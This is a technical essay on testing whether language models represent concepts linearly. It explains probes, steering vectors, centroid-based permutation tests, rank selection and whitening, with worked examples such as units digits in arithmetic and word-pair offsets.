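# Testing whether concepts are linearly represented in language models: subspaces, covariance and permutation tests

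## What it means for a concept to be linearly represented

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks, and language models in particular, encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of their internal activations. Where it holds, linear algebra is enough to find and measure a concept inside a model, and perhaps to change it. Much work in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, assumes the hypothesis without testing it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

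A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position, so a ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model produces 280 activations. After the last layer, the model compares the activation at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary to get the probabilities for the next token.

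The units digit of an answer is a convenient example of a concept. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave three publicly released models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B) two-digit sums and products such as 23 × 17, whose answer, 391, has the units digit 1. At five layers, they recorded the activation at the final equals sign, from which the model predicts the answer. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so grouping the activations for a few thousand problems by the units digit of the answer gives ten clouds of points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers who call the units digit "linearly represented" can mean at least four different things about those clouds.

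### Four claims that share the name

The oldest sense of linear representation is a constant offset. In the word vectors of early neural language models, "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a definition for concepts with two values. They take a concept to be any factor of variation that can change on its own, form pairs of words that differ only in that factor, and require all the differences to point in the same direction, though their lengths may vary. This definition fits the units digit of a product badly, because changing the last digit of 23 × 17 means changing an operand too.

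Readability is the claim that a linear probe can recover the concept. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on labelled activations without changing the model. A probe for the units digit has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each digit $k$ from 0 to 9. Given an activation $h$, it computes the score $w_k^\top h + b_k$ for each digit and outputs the digit with the highest score.

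Containment in a subspace means that whatever varies with the concept stays within a few dimensions. The units digit has ten values, so its ten group means span at most nine dimensions around their overall mean. The means can form any arrangement within that subspace, including a circle. For a concept with two values, the subspace is a line, and the containment claim is close to the offset claim.

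Finally, steerability means that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept's value in the model's output, ideally without affecting other concepts.

An offset, a probe and a steering vector for the same concept can differ, but they are easy to confuse because each is in practice a list of 4,096 numbers that people call a direction. Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that each is a sum of two features, $h = z_{\text{cat}}\,(1,0) + z_{\text{happy}}\,(1,1)$, where $z_{\text{cat}}$ measures how much a text is about cats and $z_{\text{happy}}$ measures how happy it is. Adding the steering vector $(1,0)$ makes the text more about cats. The probe that reads off $z_{\text{cat}}$ is $(1,-1)$, because its dot product with $(1,0)$ is 1 and its dot product with $(1,1)$ is 0. The correct steering vector and the correct probe for cats are therefore 45 degrees apart.

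*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the number of dimensions needed to store $m$ possible features as a sum of vectors and recover them, when at most $k$ are active in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If the features must be recovered with linear probes, at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ dimensions are needed. An activation can therefore be a sum of feature vectors even when linear probes can't recover the individual features.

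In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar separation by changing coordinates. If every activation $h$ is rewritten as $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, an offset $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. The angle between the offset and the probe depends on the coordinates, so a cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector means little without a justified choice of inner product. Park and colleagues propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal and the vectors for reading and steering a concept coincide. Their proofs cover only the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

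A probe also exploits any correlation in its training data. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly detect whether text is about men, whereas a direction built from matched pairs would not.

Experiments partly support the separation between steering and reading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, on six models, for 72 combinations. Nadaf built each steering vector by taking a model's mean activation with fifteen worked examples and subtracting its mean activation without any. To test reading, Nadaf used the logit lens, applying the model's output layer to earlier activations and checking whether the right answer ranked among the top ten tokens. Accuracy above 10 per cent counted as success for both steering and reading. Steering succeeded and the logit lens failed in 10 combinations,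 while the reverse happened in only 3. However, the logit lens is not a trained probe, and a small nonlinear network recovered the answer in 5 of those 10 combinations. The steering vector also represents the task, whereas the logit lens tests for the answer, so some of the gap may come from comparing two different concepts.

### All features, or some

Most papers adopt the claim that neural networks represent features (the field's usual word for concepts) as directions in activation space, which leaves open how many features are represented this way. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong form of the claim, in which all or the vast majority of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some or many are.

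Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form. Days of the week lie on a circle in some language models. A recurrent network stored the position of a token in concentric layers, and no flat boundary can separate an inner layer from the one around it. The circle contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it lies in a plane, so it is consistent with the subspace claim.

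The weak form has the opposite problem. One convincing example establishes it, and the literature has dozens. No failure counts against it, because it claims only that some features are linearly represented. Refuting it would require checking every feature of every model, including new models with new activation spaces as they appear. Smith regards the weak form as well supported, which seems right, but that support is little help in predicting whether another concept is linearly represented. For example, finding that gender is linearly represented is a poor reason to expect the same of the units digit.

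### One model, one location, one feature, one dataset

Lee and colleagues therefore drop the quantifier and make the hypothesis a claim about a single feature. The researcher first has to fix a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. Specifying the feature means giving its possible values, the function $y_f$ that assigns the correct value to each input $x$, a loss $\ell_f$ that scores errors, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Write $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation. The feature is linearly represented at $l$ if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

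$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

In words, some linear map predicts the feature from the activation with an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$. For the units digit, $M$ could be GPT-J, $l$ the equals sign at layer 14, and $\mathcal{D}$ a set of multiplication problems. If the loss is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires a linear probe that gets at least 95 per cent of the digits right. The definition leaves the choice of $\varepsilon$ open, but the claim becomes falsifiable once someone specifies a value.

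Small changes to these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether a concept is linearly represented. Researchers trained probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that distinguished "mine" from "yours" on the same boards reached 99 per cent at one middle layer. The dataset matters as much. By adding and subtracting vectors, GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. In GPT-J, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but did not find one from companies to their chief executives. Companies and their chief executives are seldom mentioned together in training text.

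The distribution can also be narrower than a paper's main claim suggests. Kumar and colleagues kept only multiplication problems whose product is a single token in all three models, which left 3,023 of 10,000. For each model, they then kept only the problems it answered correctly, which left 2,751 for GPT-J. Their findings about multiplication therefore cover only problems the model gets right, mostly those with small products.

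Those 2,751 activations have 4,096 coordinates each. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. The expectation in the definition is over the whole distribution, not the training sample, so accuracy must be measured on problems the probe has not seen. A comparison with shuffled labels also guards against overfitting. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, adds a stricter requirement. It calls a feature "weakly" decodable if a probe works on new data of the same kind it was trained on, and "strongly" decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the researcher alters the input factors on which the feature depends. In Lee and colleagues' terms, altering those factors changes $\mathcal{D}$.

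All this concerns what they call the formation of a representation, the step from input to activation. Its use is the step from activation to output, which a probe does not test. To show use, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the model's behaviour changes. For example, one could replace the relevant part of the activation for 23 × 17 with the same part from a problem whose answer ends in 4. If the model uses that part, its answer should move from 391 towards 394. If it still answers 391, either the model did not use the digit at that location, even though it was readable there, or it had a second copy elsewhere. Between establishing readability and testing use, Kumar and colleagues also ask what shape the points form and whether that shape belongs to the concept under test or to a related one.

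A test on group means is a test of formation, but a weaker one than the inequality, because it can detect a difference even when the concept is barely readable. For example, if two groups of 10,000 activations each have means that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation along one direction only, the difference is about seven times its standard error, so almost no shuffling of the labels would produce one as large. Yet the best threshold along that direction classifies only about 52 per cent of the activations correctly.

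### Atomic and joint concepts

An atomic concept is a labelled property that an analysis treats as one variable, such as the units digit or the carry. A joint concept is a label that combines two or more atomic concepts, such as the pair of units digits of the two operands, which is (3, 7) for 23 × 17. Kumar and colleagues call atomic concepts "single" concepts. They use 41 of these for addition and 47 for multiplication, along with ten joint concepts for each task.

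A pair of digits has 100 possible values, so the mean activations for those values could vary along up to 99 dimensions. If the model only adds one vector for the first digit to another for the second, the means vary along at most 18 dimensions, nine for each digit. A joint label can therefore separate activations very well even if the model represents nothing about the pair beyond its individual digits.

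Whether a concept counts as "atomic" depends on how people label concepts, not on the model. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Similarly, three colours and three shapes can be labelled as six simple concepts or combined into nine coloured shapes.

The terms "atom" and "atomic" have another meaning in work on dictionaries of directions that a network learns without concept labels. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that atomic features are the elements from which a model builds all its activations. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses "atoms" for units of a model's representations. These atoms need not match anyone's labels. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared learned atoms with the units of meaning in HowNet, a knowledge base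 that experts annotated by hand, and found that near one-to-one matches were rare.

"Atomic" concepts also need not be independent. In multiplication, the units carry is the tens digit of the product of the two units digits, so for 3 × 7 = 21 the carry is 2. The two units digits determine the carry, so we can't vary it while holding them fixed, which Park and colleagues would require for the concepts to be separable. The two units digits also determine the units digit of the answer. The products of two digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the mean activation for units digit 1 is a weighted average of the mean activations for those three products. Even if a model represented only the product of the units digits, and did not represent the last digit separately, grouping its activations by last digit would still generally give ten different means.

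## The test step by step

If activations are sorted into ten groups by digit, the group means will differ even when the digits are assigned at random, because each mean comes from a finite sample. To find any linear trace of a concept, a researcher has to show that the means differ by more than they would with random labels. The number of directions in which they differ by more than this gives the rank of the concept subspace.

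### Splitting the covariance

Write $x$ for an activation, $y$ for its concept value, $\mu_v$ for the centroid of value $v$ (the mean activation of all inputs with that value) and $\bar\mu$ for the overall mean. An activation's deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

$$x-\bar\mu=(x-\mu_y)+(\mu_y-\bar\mu).$$

Covariance is the average of $(x-\bar\mu)(x-\bar\mu)^\top$. Substituting the sum gives four terms, and the two that mix the brackets average to zero, because deviations from a centroid cancel within each group. The other two make up the law of total covariance:

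$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y)]+\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]).$$

The first term is the average conditional covariance, which measures how much activations vary among inputs that share a value. For the units digit, it includes the difference between the activations for 23 × 17 and 13 × 7, which both end in 1. The second term is the between-class covariance. It measures how far the centroids lie from the overall mean and in which directions, with each value weighted by its share of the inputs.

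Six activations with two coordinates are enough to follow the whole test by hand. Value A has (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, −1), and value B has (−2, 1), (−3, −1) and (−4, 0). The centroids are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the overall mean is (0, 0), and the law reads

$$\begin{pmatrix}29/3&0\\0&2/3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&0\\0&2/3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept accounts for 9 of the 9.67 units of variance along the first coordinate and for none along the second.

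### The centroid matrix

With 4,096 coordinates, the between-class covariance has 4,096 rows and columns, but there is no need to compute it. Kumar and colleagues instead stack the centroids in a matrix $C$ with one row per value,

$$C_{v,:}=\sqrt{N_v/N}\,(\mu_v-\bar\mu)^\top,$$

where $N_v$ of the $N$ inputs have value $v$. Multiplying out gives $C^\top C=\sum_v \frac{N_v}{N}(\mu_v-\bar\mu)(\mu_v-\bar\mu)^\top$, which is the between-class covariance. Without the square-root weights, a value with 30 inputs would influence the result as much as one with 500, although its centroid is much noisier.

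The singular value decomposition (SVD) of $C$ is $C=\sum_j s_j u_j q_j^\top$. The $u_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors with one entry per value, the $q_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors in activation space, and the singular values $s_j$ run from largest to smallest. Since $C^\top C\,q_j=s_j^2 q_j$, the between-class covariance $C^\top C$ is diagonal in the coordinates $q_1, q_2, \dots$, and $s_j^2$ is the variance of the centroids along $q_j$. In the example, the rows of $C$ are $(3/\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(-3/\sqrt2, 0)$, so the only nonzero squared singular value is 9 and its direction is $(1, 0)$.

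A concept with $V$ values gives at most $V-1$ such directions, because the $V$ rows of $C$ are linearly dependent. Multiplying each row by $\sqrt{N_v/N}$ and adding the results gives $\sum_v \frac{N_v}{N}(\mu_v-\bar\mu)$, which is zero because $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean of the centroids.

### Concepts that change only the spread

The test misses a concept that changes how widely the activations spread without moving their mean. If value A gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0) while value B gives (5, 0) and (−5, 0), both centroids are (0, 0) and $C$ is zero, even though the distance from the origin always identifies the value. The two values differ only in their conditional covariances. The test would also miss concentric layers around a common centre, like those in the recurrent network mentioned earlier.

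Checking whether the class means are equal is close to the right test for linear representation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that the class means are all equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The proof that equal means rule out a better linear predictor is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If the class means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, so guessing it every time does at least as well.

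Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training probes, are convex, but the error rate is not. Suppose that activations with value A lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1 along some line, and those with value B lie at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 75 per cent of the activations correctly. So a concept can have equal centroids and still satisfy Lee and colleagues' definition, if the loss is the error rate and the tolerance is loose enough.

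### Shuffling the labels

To learn how large the singular values get by chance, the researcher shuffles the labels among the inputs, then recomputes the centroids and repeats the SVD. Shuffling leaves the activations and group sizes unchanged. The singular values from many shuffles form the permutation null. Measuring the shuffled centroids along the observed directions $q_j$ instead of repeating the SVD would be a mistake, because those directions best separate the real groups.

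Some variance between the groups remains after the labels are shuffled. Shuffling amounts to sampling without replacement, so the squared singular values add up, on average, to a fraction $(V-1)/(N-1)$ of the total variance. For ten digits ($V=10$) and the 2,751 multiplication problems that GPT-J answered correctly ($N=2{,}751$), this is 9/2,750, or about 0.3 per cent.

In the worked example, there are 20 ways to give label A to three of the six activations. The actual labelling has a squared singular value of 9, and so does the labelling with A and B swapped. The next largest value is 26/9, or about 2.9, which comes from grouping (3, 1) and (4, −1) with (−2, 1). The p-value is the share of labellings that reach the observed value, so $p=2/20=0.1$.

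Moving the two groups a thousand units apart would not lower this p-value, because swapping the labels would still give the same statistic as the real labelling. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the general count of distinct values. If the statistic ignores which group is which, two groups of three allow only ten distinct values, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Groups of two and four allow 15, for a minimum of 0.067. The p-value can therefore never get as low as 0.05 with six inputs split into two groups. It can with seven, because groups of three and four allow 35 distinct values and a minimum of 0.029.

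The permutation null also assumes that activations have the same distribution whatever their label, so a difference in spread violates it even if the means are equal. This does little harm when the groups are the same size, but when they aren't, a concept that changes only the spread can pass a test meant to detect differences in means. For example, suppose 30 inputs have one value of the concept and a variance of 100 along some direction, while 970 have the other value and a variance of 1, with equal true means. The small group's centroid is so noisy that the observed between-class variance is on average about 24 times what shuffling produces, and the test would reject the null more often than not.

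To get the rank, Kumar and colleagues compare the singular values in order. Let $\lambda_j$ be the $j$-th squared singular value, and let $\tau_j$ be a high percentile (they use the 99th) of the $j$-th squared singular value over the shuffles. The rank is

$$r=\max\{q \mid \lambda_j>\tau_j \text{ for all } j\le q\}.$$

The test compares the largest observed value with the largest shuffled value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The rank is the number of directions that pass before the first failure. If the first three directions pass and the fourth fails, the rank is 3, even if the fifth would pass. If the first fails, the rank is 0 and the test has found no evidence of the concept.

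### Directions after the first

If the first direction is real, comparing the second singular value with its shuffled counterpart is too lenient. For example, a concept may have three values whose true centroids differ along only one direction. The first observed singular value reflects that difference, so the second is the largest that noise produces in the remaining directions. In the shuffled data, noise produces both singular values, so the test compares the largest singular value from noise in the observed data with the second largest from noise in the shuffled data.

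If thousands of dimensions had equal noise and the first direction were unmistakable but contributed little to the total variance, a nominal 5 per cent test would accept the spurious second direction about 30 per cent of the time. This error shrinks as the variance along the first direction grows, because that direction then accounts for the first singular value in the shuffled data as well.

Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, identify the same fault in a related method. Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of variables and finds the pair of linear combinations, one from each set, that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. Shuffling one set against the other simulates data with no correlated pairs, which is the right null only for the first pair. To fix this, they remove the pairs already found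 from both sets before shuffling to test the next one. For centroids, this means removing the direction $q_1$ from the activations and the matching contrast $u_1$ from the labels.

Stopping at the first failure also limits the false positives that come from testing many pairs. Winkler and colleagues simulated 100 observations of 16 and 20 unrelated variables. When they tested each pair separately at the 5 per cent level, at least one was significant in 18.3 per cent of the simulations. A procedure equivalent to stopping at the first failure reduced this to 4.7 per cent. These simulations contained no real correlations, so they didn't test how often the rule accepts a false second direction after a true first one. Comparing every singular value with the largest one from the shuffled data is a simple safeguard, but it is strict for later directions and will miss some weak ones.

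The question of how many directions to keep also arises in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few unobserved factors. Horn proposed parallel analysis to answer it in 1965. In its common modern form, the researcher shuffles each column of the data matrix separately, which destroys the correlations between variables, and keeps factors in order as long as their singular values exceed those of the shuffled matrix. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that this method finds the large factors when the data have many dimensions and each factor affects many variables. Shuffling leaves the noise as it was but makes the factors resemble noise.

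If a factor is very strong, what remains of it after permutation raises the apparent noise level and hides weaker factors, which is called shadowing. In simulations in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017), a factor of strength 6 began to go undetected when a second factor reached a strength of about 30. This agrees with *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), where shadowing occurred only if one signal was more than four times as strong as the other. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of existing versions.

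Shuffling labels, by contrast, leaves every activation unchanged, so a strong concept direction remains a single direction instead of becoming noise spread over all coordinates. In the centroid test, accepting too many directions is therefore a greater risk than shadowing.

Dobriban and Owen counter shadowing by subtracting each factor from the data before testing for the next, but this can find too many factors. They compared four rules on genetic data from 1,043 people with 9,730 markers each. Parallel analysis found 212 factors. Replacing the shuffles with a formula for the largest singular value of pure noise gave 122. Subtracting each factor as it was found lowered the threshold every time and gave 1,042, the most that the data allow. A stricter version, which also required a good estimate of each factor's direction, gave 4. The reported rank can therefore depend heavily on the stopping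 rule, but the significance of the first direction does not depend on it.

### P-values of zero

With thousands of inputs, nobody can go through every possible labelling, so researchers draw $m$ random shuffles and count the number $b$ that match or exceed the observed statistic. The obvious estimate, $b/m$, is zero when no shuffle does so. Phipson and Smyth show that the correct value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

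If the labels are irrelevant, the observed statistic is equally likely to have any rank among all $m+1$ statistics, so it ranks first with probability $1/(m+1)$. With 20 shuffles, a nominal 5 per cent test that used $b/m$ as the p-value would reject 9.5 per cent of true nulls.

For a single test with 1,000 shuffles the difference is negligible, but it matters across many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 of them would get an estimated p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant under any correction for multiple testing.

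The formula gives an exact p-value if no two shuffles are equivalent and none is equivalent to the original labelling. If shuffles can repeat, the p-value is slightly too high, which makes false positives less likely. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that including the original labelling among the shuffles has the same effect as adding one to the numerator and denominator.

### Repeated inputs

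Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of labels would be equally likely if the concept had no effect. Repeated inputs violate this. Copying each activation in the worked example once gives twelve activations. The centroids and the squared singular value of 9 stay the same, but there are now 924 equal splits, and still only two reach that value. The p-value drops from 0.1 to 0.002 without any new information. A similar problem arises when a researcher takes fifty token positions from each text, or ten paraphrases of each question, and treats them as independent. Winkler and colleagues allow only shuffles that preserve the dependence between inputs. If all the tokens of a text share a label, for example, the researcher shuffles labels between whole texts.

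Arithmetic problems contain a less obvious kind of repetition, because the 8,415 addition problems that GPT-J answered correctly, out of 10,000, have only 100 possible first operands. Suppose the model stored each operand as an arbitrary vector, so that 3, 13 and 23 had nothing in common. Grouping the problems by the units digit of the first operand would still put about 9/99, or 9 per cent, of the operand's variance between the groups, because each centroid would average only ten of these vectors. Shuffling labels among problems puts only about 0.1 per cent of the total variance there, so the test would almost certainly give a significant result for the units digit. To test for the digit rather than the operand, a researcher would have to shuffle digits among the 100 operands. Kumar and colleagues shuffle labels among problems, so a significant result for an operand's digit doesn't rule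 out that the model stores each operand as an arbitrary vector.

Removing unwanted variables can also break exchangeability. For example, a researcher might use regression to subtract the effect of sentence length from both the activations and the labels, then shuffle the residuals. Subtracting $R$ variables confines the residuals of $N$ inputs to a subspace of $N-R$ dimensions, but shuffling moves them out of that subspace. Winkler and colleagues show that correlations in the real data then tend to exceed those in the shuffled data even when there is no true association. They avoid this by rewriting the residuals as $N-R$ exchangeable values before shuffling.

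### Many tests, and choices made on the same data

Interpretability studies usually test several concepts or layers. Kumar and colleagues test 108 concepts at five layers of three models, which makes 1,620 tests before they vary the preprocessing. If no concept had an effect, about 16 of these would still pass at the 1 per cent level. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would require p-values below 0.05/1,620. With $m$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so each test would need more than 32,000 shuffles.

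The tests also depend on one another, because the same concept recurs at several layers and some concepts are functions of others. Kumar and colleagues therefore report counts of significant results without a joint significance test. For one concept at several layers, an alternative is to apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the largest statistic. The statistics first need a common scale, because otherwise the late layers would determine the result. The average length of the activations grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama between the earliest and latest layers that Kumar and colleagues examined.

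Recording the largest statistic also corrects for looking at every layer and then testing only the best one. For each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat any choice that depends on the labels, unless they made that choice on separate data.

The same applies to measurements inside a subspace that the labels helped to find. If we randomly assign ten labels to 2,751 activations with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, each group's centroid lies more than three standard deviations from the overall mean, measured along the line joining the two. The random groups look well separated when projected onto the nine centroid directions, and a probe trained and tested on the same activations would be very accurate, but new activations would show no separation.

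*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) guards against this by using three separate sets of data: one to estimate the subspace, one to train a probe on it and one to test the probe. The erasure method from *LEACE* guarantees that no linear information about a concept remains in the data used to fit it, but in the paper's experiments some remained in unseen data.

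### What whitening changes

The squared singular values of $C$ are variances, so they depend on the units of each coordinate. If the second coordinate in the worked example were ten times as large, the observed value would still be 9, because the centroids do not differ along that coordinate. But the centroids of many shuffled groupings do differ along it by chance, so 14 of the 20 splits would give a value of at least 9. The p-value would rise from 0.1 to 0.7, although the two groups would be just as easy to tell apart.

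Whitening removes this dependence. It transforms the activations linearly so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. In the example, this means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

| Activations | Observed squared singular value | Largest value from a different grouping | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Second coordinate ten times as large | 9 | 45.4 | 0.7 |
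| Either version after whitening | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.1 |

After whitening, a squared singular value is the share of the variance along its direction that comes from differences between the groups, here 9 out of 9.67. The test now measures how far apart the centroids are relative to the spread, rather than only how far apart they are. This makes a concept confined to a low-variance direction easier to detect, but it also gives more weight to chance differences in such directions, so the runner-up in the example rises from about a third of the observed value to more than four fifths.

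Whitened centroid analysis is canonical correlation analysis between the activations and the labels, where the labels are coded as one column of zeros and ones for each value. Linear discriminant analysis, which maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, finds the same directions. Kumar and colleagues do not whiten before their permutation test.

Whitening removes the dependence on units. Replacing every activation $h$ with $Ah$, for an invertible matrix $A$, changes the total covariance from $\Sigma$ to $A\Sigma A^\top$ and the between-class covariance from $\Sigma_B$ to $A\Sigma_B A^\top$. But the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_B$, which are the squared singular values after whitening, stay the same.

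Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear change preserves exact rank, canonical correlations and whether one subspace contains another. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, the leading principal subspace and ranks based on a relative threshold. Norms, distances and ranks based on an absolute threshold can change even under uniform rescaling. The number of dimensions that the true centroids span is an exact rank, so it does not depend on the coordinates. The unwhitened test's estimate of that number is preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, which multiply the observed and shuffled singular values by the same factor.

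Whether whitening matters depends on where in the model the activations come from. Attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors through dot products. Yao and colleagues point out that in ordinary attention, multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose doesn't change the model's output. An unwhitened test on the keys could therefore give different p-values for two models that behave identically. The same change doesn't affect the activations that pass from layer to layer, which Kumar and colleagues analysed.

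Whitening requires the inverse of a covariance matrix with more than eight million distinct entries. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 8,415 activations in 4,096 dimensions would range from about 0.09 to 2.9 along the principal directions of the sample, by a standard result on random matrices that Dobriban and Owen use. Whitening divides by these estimates, so it magnifies the noise where they happen to be small. Kumar and colleagues repeated their discriminant analysis in all 4,096 dimensions as a check, but did not interpret its eigenvalues because sampling noise inflates them.

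Whitening makes the test useless when there are fewer activations than dimensions, as with the 2,751 multiplication problems. Linear functions can then generally fit any labelling, so all nine squared singular values after whitening equal 1 for the real labels and for every shuffle. Yao and colleagues cite a general form of this result, which is that no similarity measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can distinguish two sets of full-rank activations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

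Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a mixture

$$(1-\rho)\hat\Sigma+\rho\,\bar\sigma^2 I,$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance per dimension, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. Standard formulas choose $\rho$ from the data, with more shrinkage when there are few inputs per dimension. Within the subspaces they find, Kumar and colleagues use such formulas whenever there are fewer than ten inputs per dimension. They also drop any value with fewer than 30 inputs, because small groups give unstable estimates of the conditional covariance.

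Whitening is meant to make the result independent of the original coordinates. Shrinking the covariance matrix toward the identity partly undoes this, because the identity assigns the same variance to every direction in those coordinates. Keeping only the leading principal components before whitening has the same drawback, since a change of units can change which components are kept.

Whitening also affects how to interpret the angles between concepts. Yao and colleagues cite an argument that directions in high-dimensional spaces already tend to be nearly orthogonal, and that whitening can make them more so. Two concept directions at right angles in whitened activations are therefore weak evidence that the model learned to represent the concepts separately.

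## Word pairs and noun categories

A language model predicts the next token by comparing its last activation with a stored output vector for each token. If $h$ is the activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$, the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{h^\top\gamma(y)}$. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are $h^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, so the difference between the two output vectors is a linear probe for choosing between the words. If gender is a constant offset between the output vectors of paired words, "actress" minus "actor" points in the same direction as "queen" minus "king", and one probe works for every such pair.

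Output vectors are an easy place to look for linear representation because they don't depend on a prompt, the vocabulary is finite, and people can label words by hand.

### Differences between paired words

Park and colleagues tested their definition of a constant offset on the output vectors of LLaMA-2 7B, which have 4,096 dimensions and cover a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 641 counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in the concept under test, such as "accept" and "accepted" for the past tense. The pairs covered 27 concepts, with between 4 pairs (pronouns and their possessives) and 63 pairs (singular and plural nouns) for each. Ten of the concepts were verb forms and words derived from verbs, and four were translations between two languages. The pairs for 18 concepts came from an existing collection of analogies, those for eight more were written by ChatGPT-4, and those for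 countries and their capitals came from a published list.

Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some of the remaining tokens are also fragments of other words. For example, the token for the French word "est" also begins "estuary" and "estrange", so its vector is a noisy representation of the French word.

For each concept, Park and colleagues averaged the difference vectors to get a concept direction and projected each difference onto it. When projecting a pair's difference, they left that pair out of the average, because including it would pull the average toward it. For example, four difference vectors of equal length at right angles to one another would each have a cosine of 0.5 with their mean, even though they are unrelated. For comparison, they also projected the differences for 100,000 random word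 pairs onto the same direction.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". This concept had 13 pairs, more than several concepts that passed, so a shortage of pairs probably doesn't explain the failure. The count is somewhat uncertain because Park and colleagues judged success from histograms and gave no threshold or p-value. They also describe the part relation as the sole exception in the main text, but as an example of "some concepts" that failed in the appendix.

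The comparison is closer to the centroid test than it might seem. If $y_i^0$ and $y_i^1$ are the two words of pair $i$, the average difference is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[\gamma(y_i^1)-\gamma(y_i^0)\right]=\frac1n\sum_i\gamma(y_i^1)-\frac1n\sum_i\gamma(y_i^0),$$

which is the difference between two centroids. Pairing "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen" would not change it. What the pairs provide is balance: the masculine and feminine words cover the same topics, so topic cannot explain why their centroids differ.

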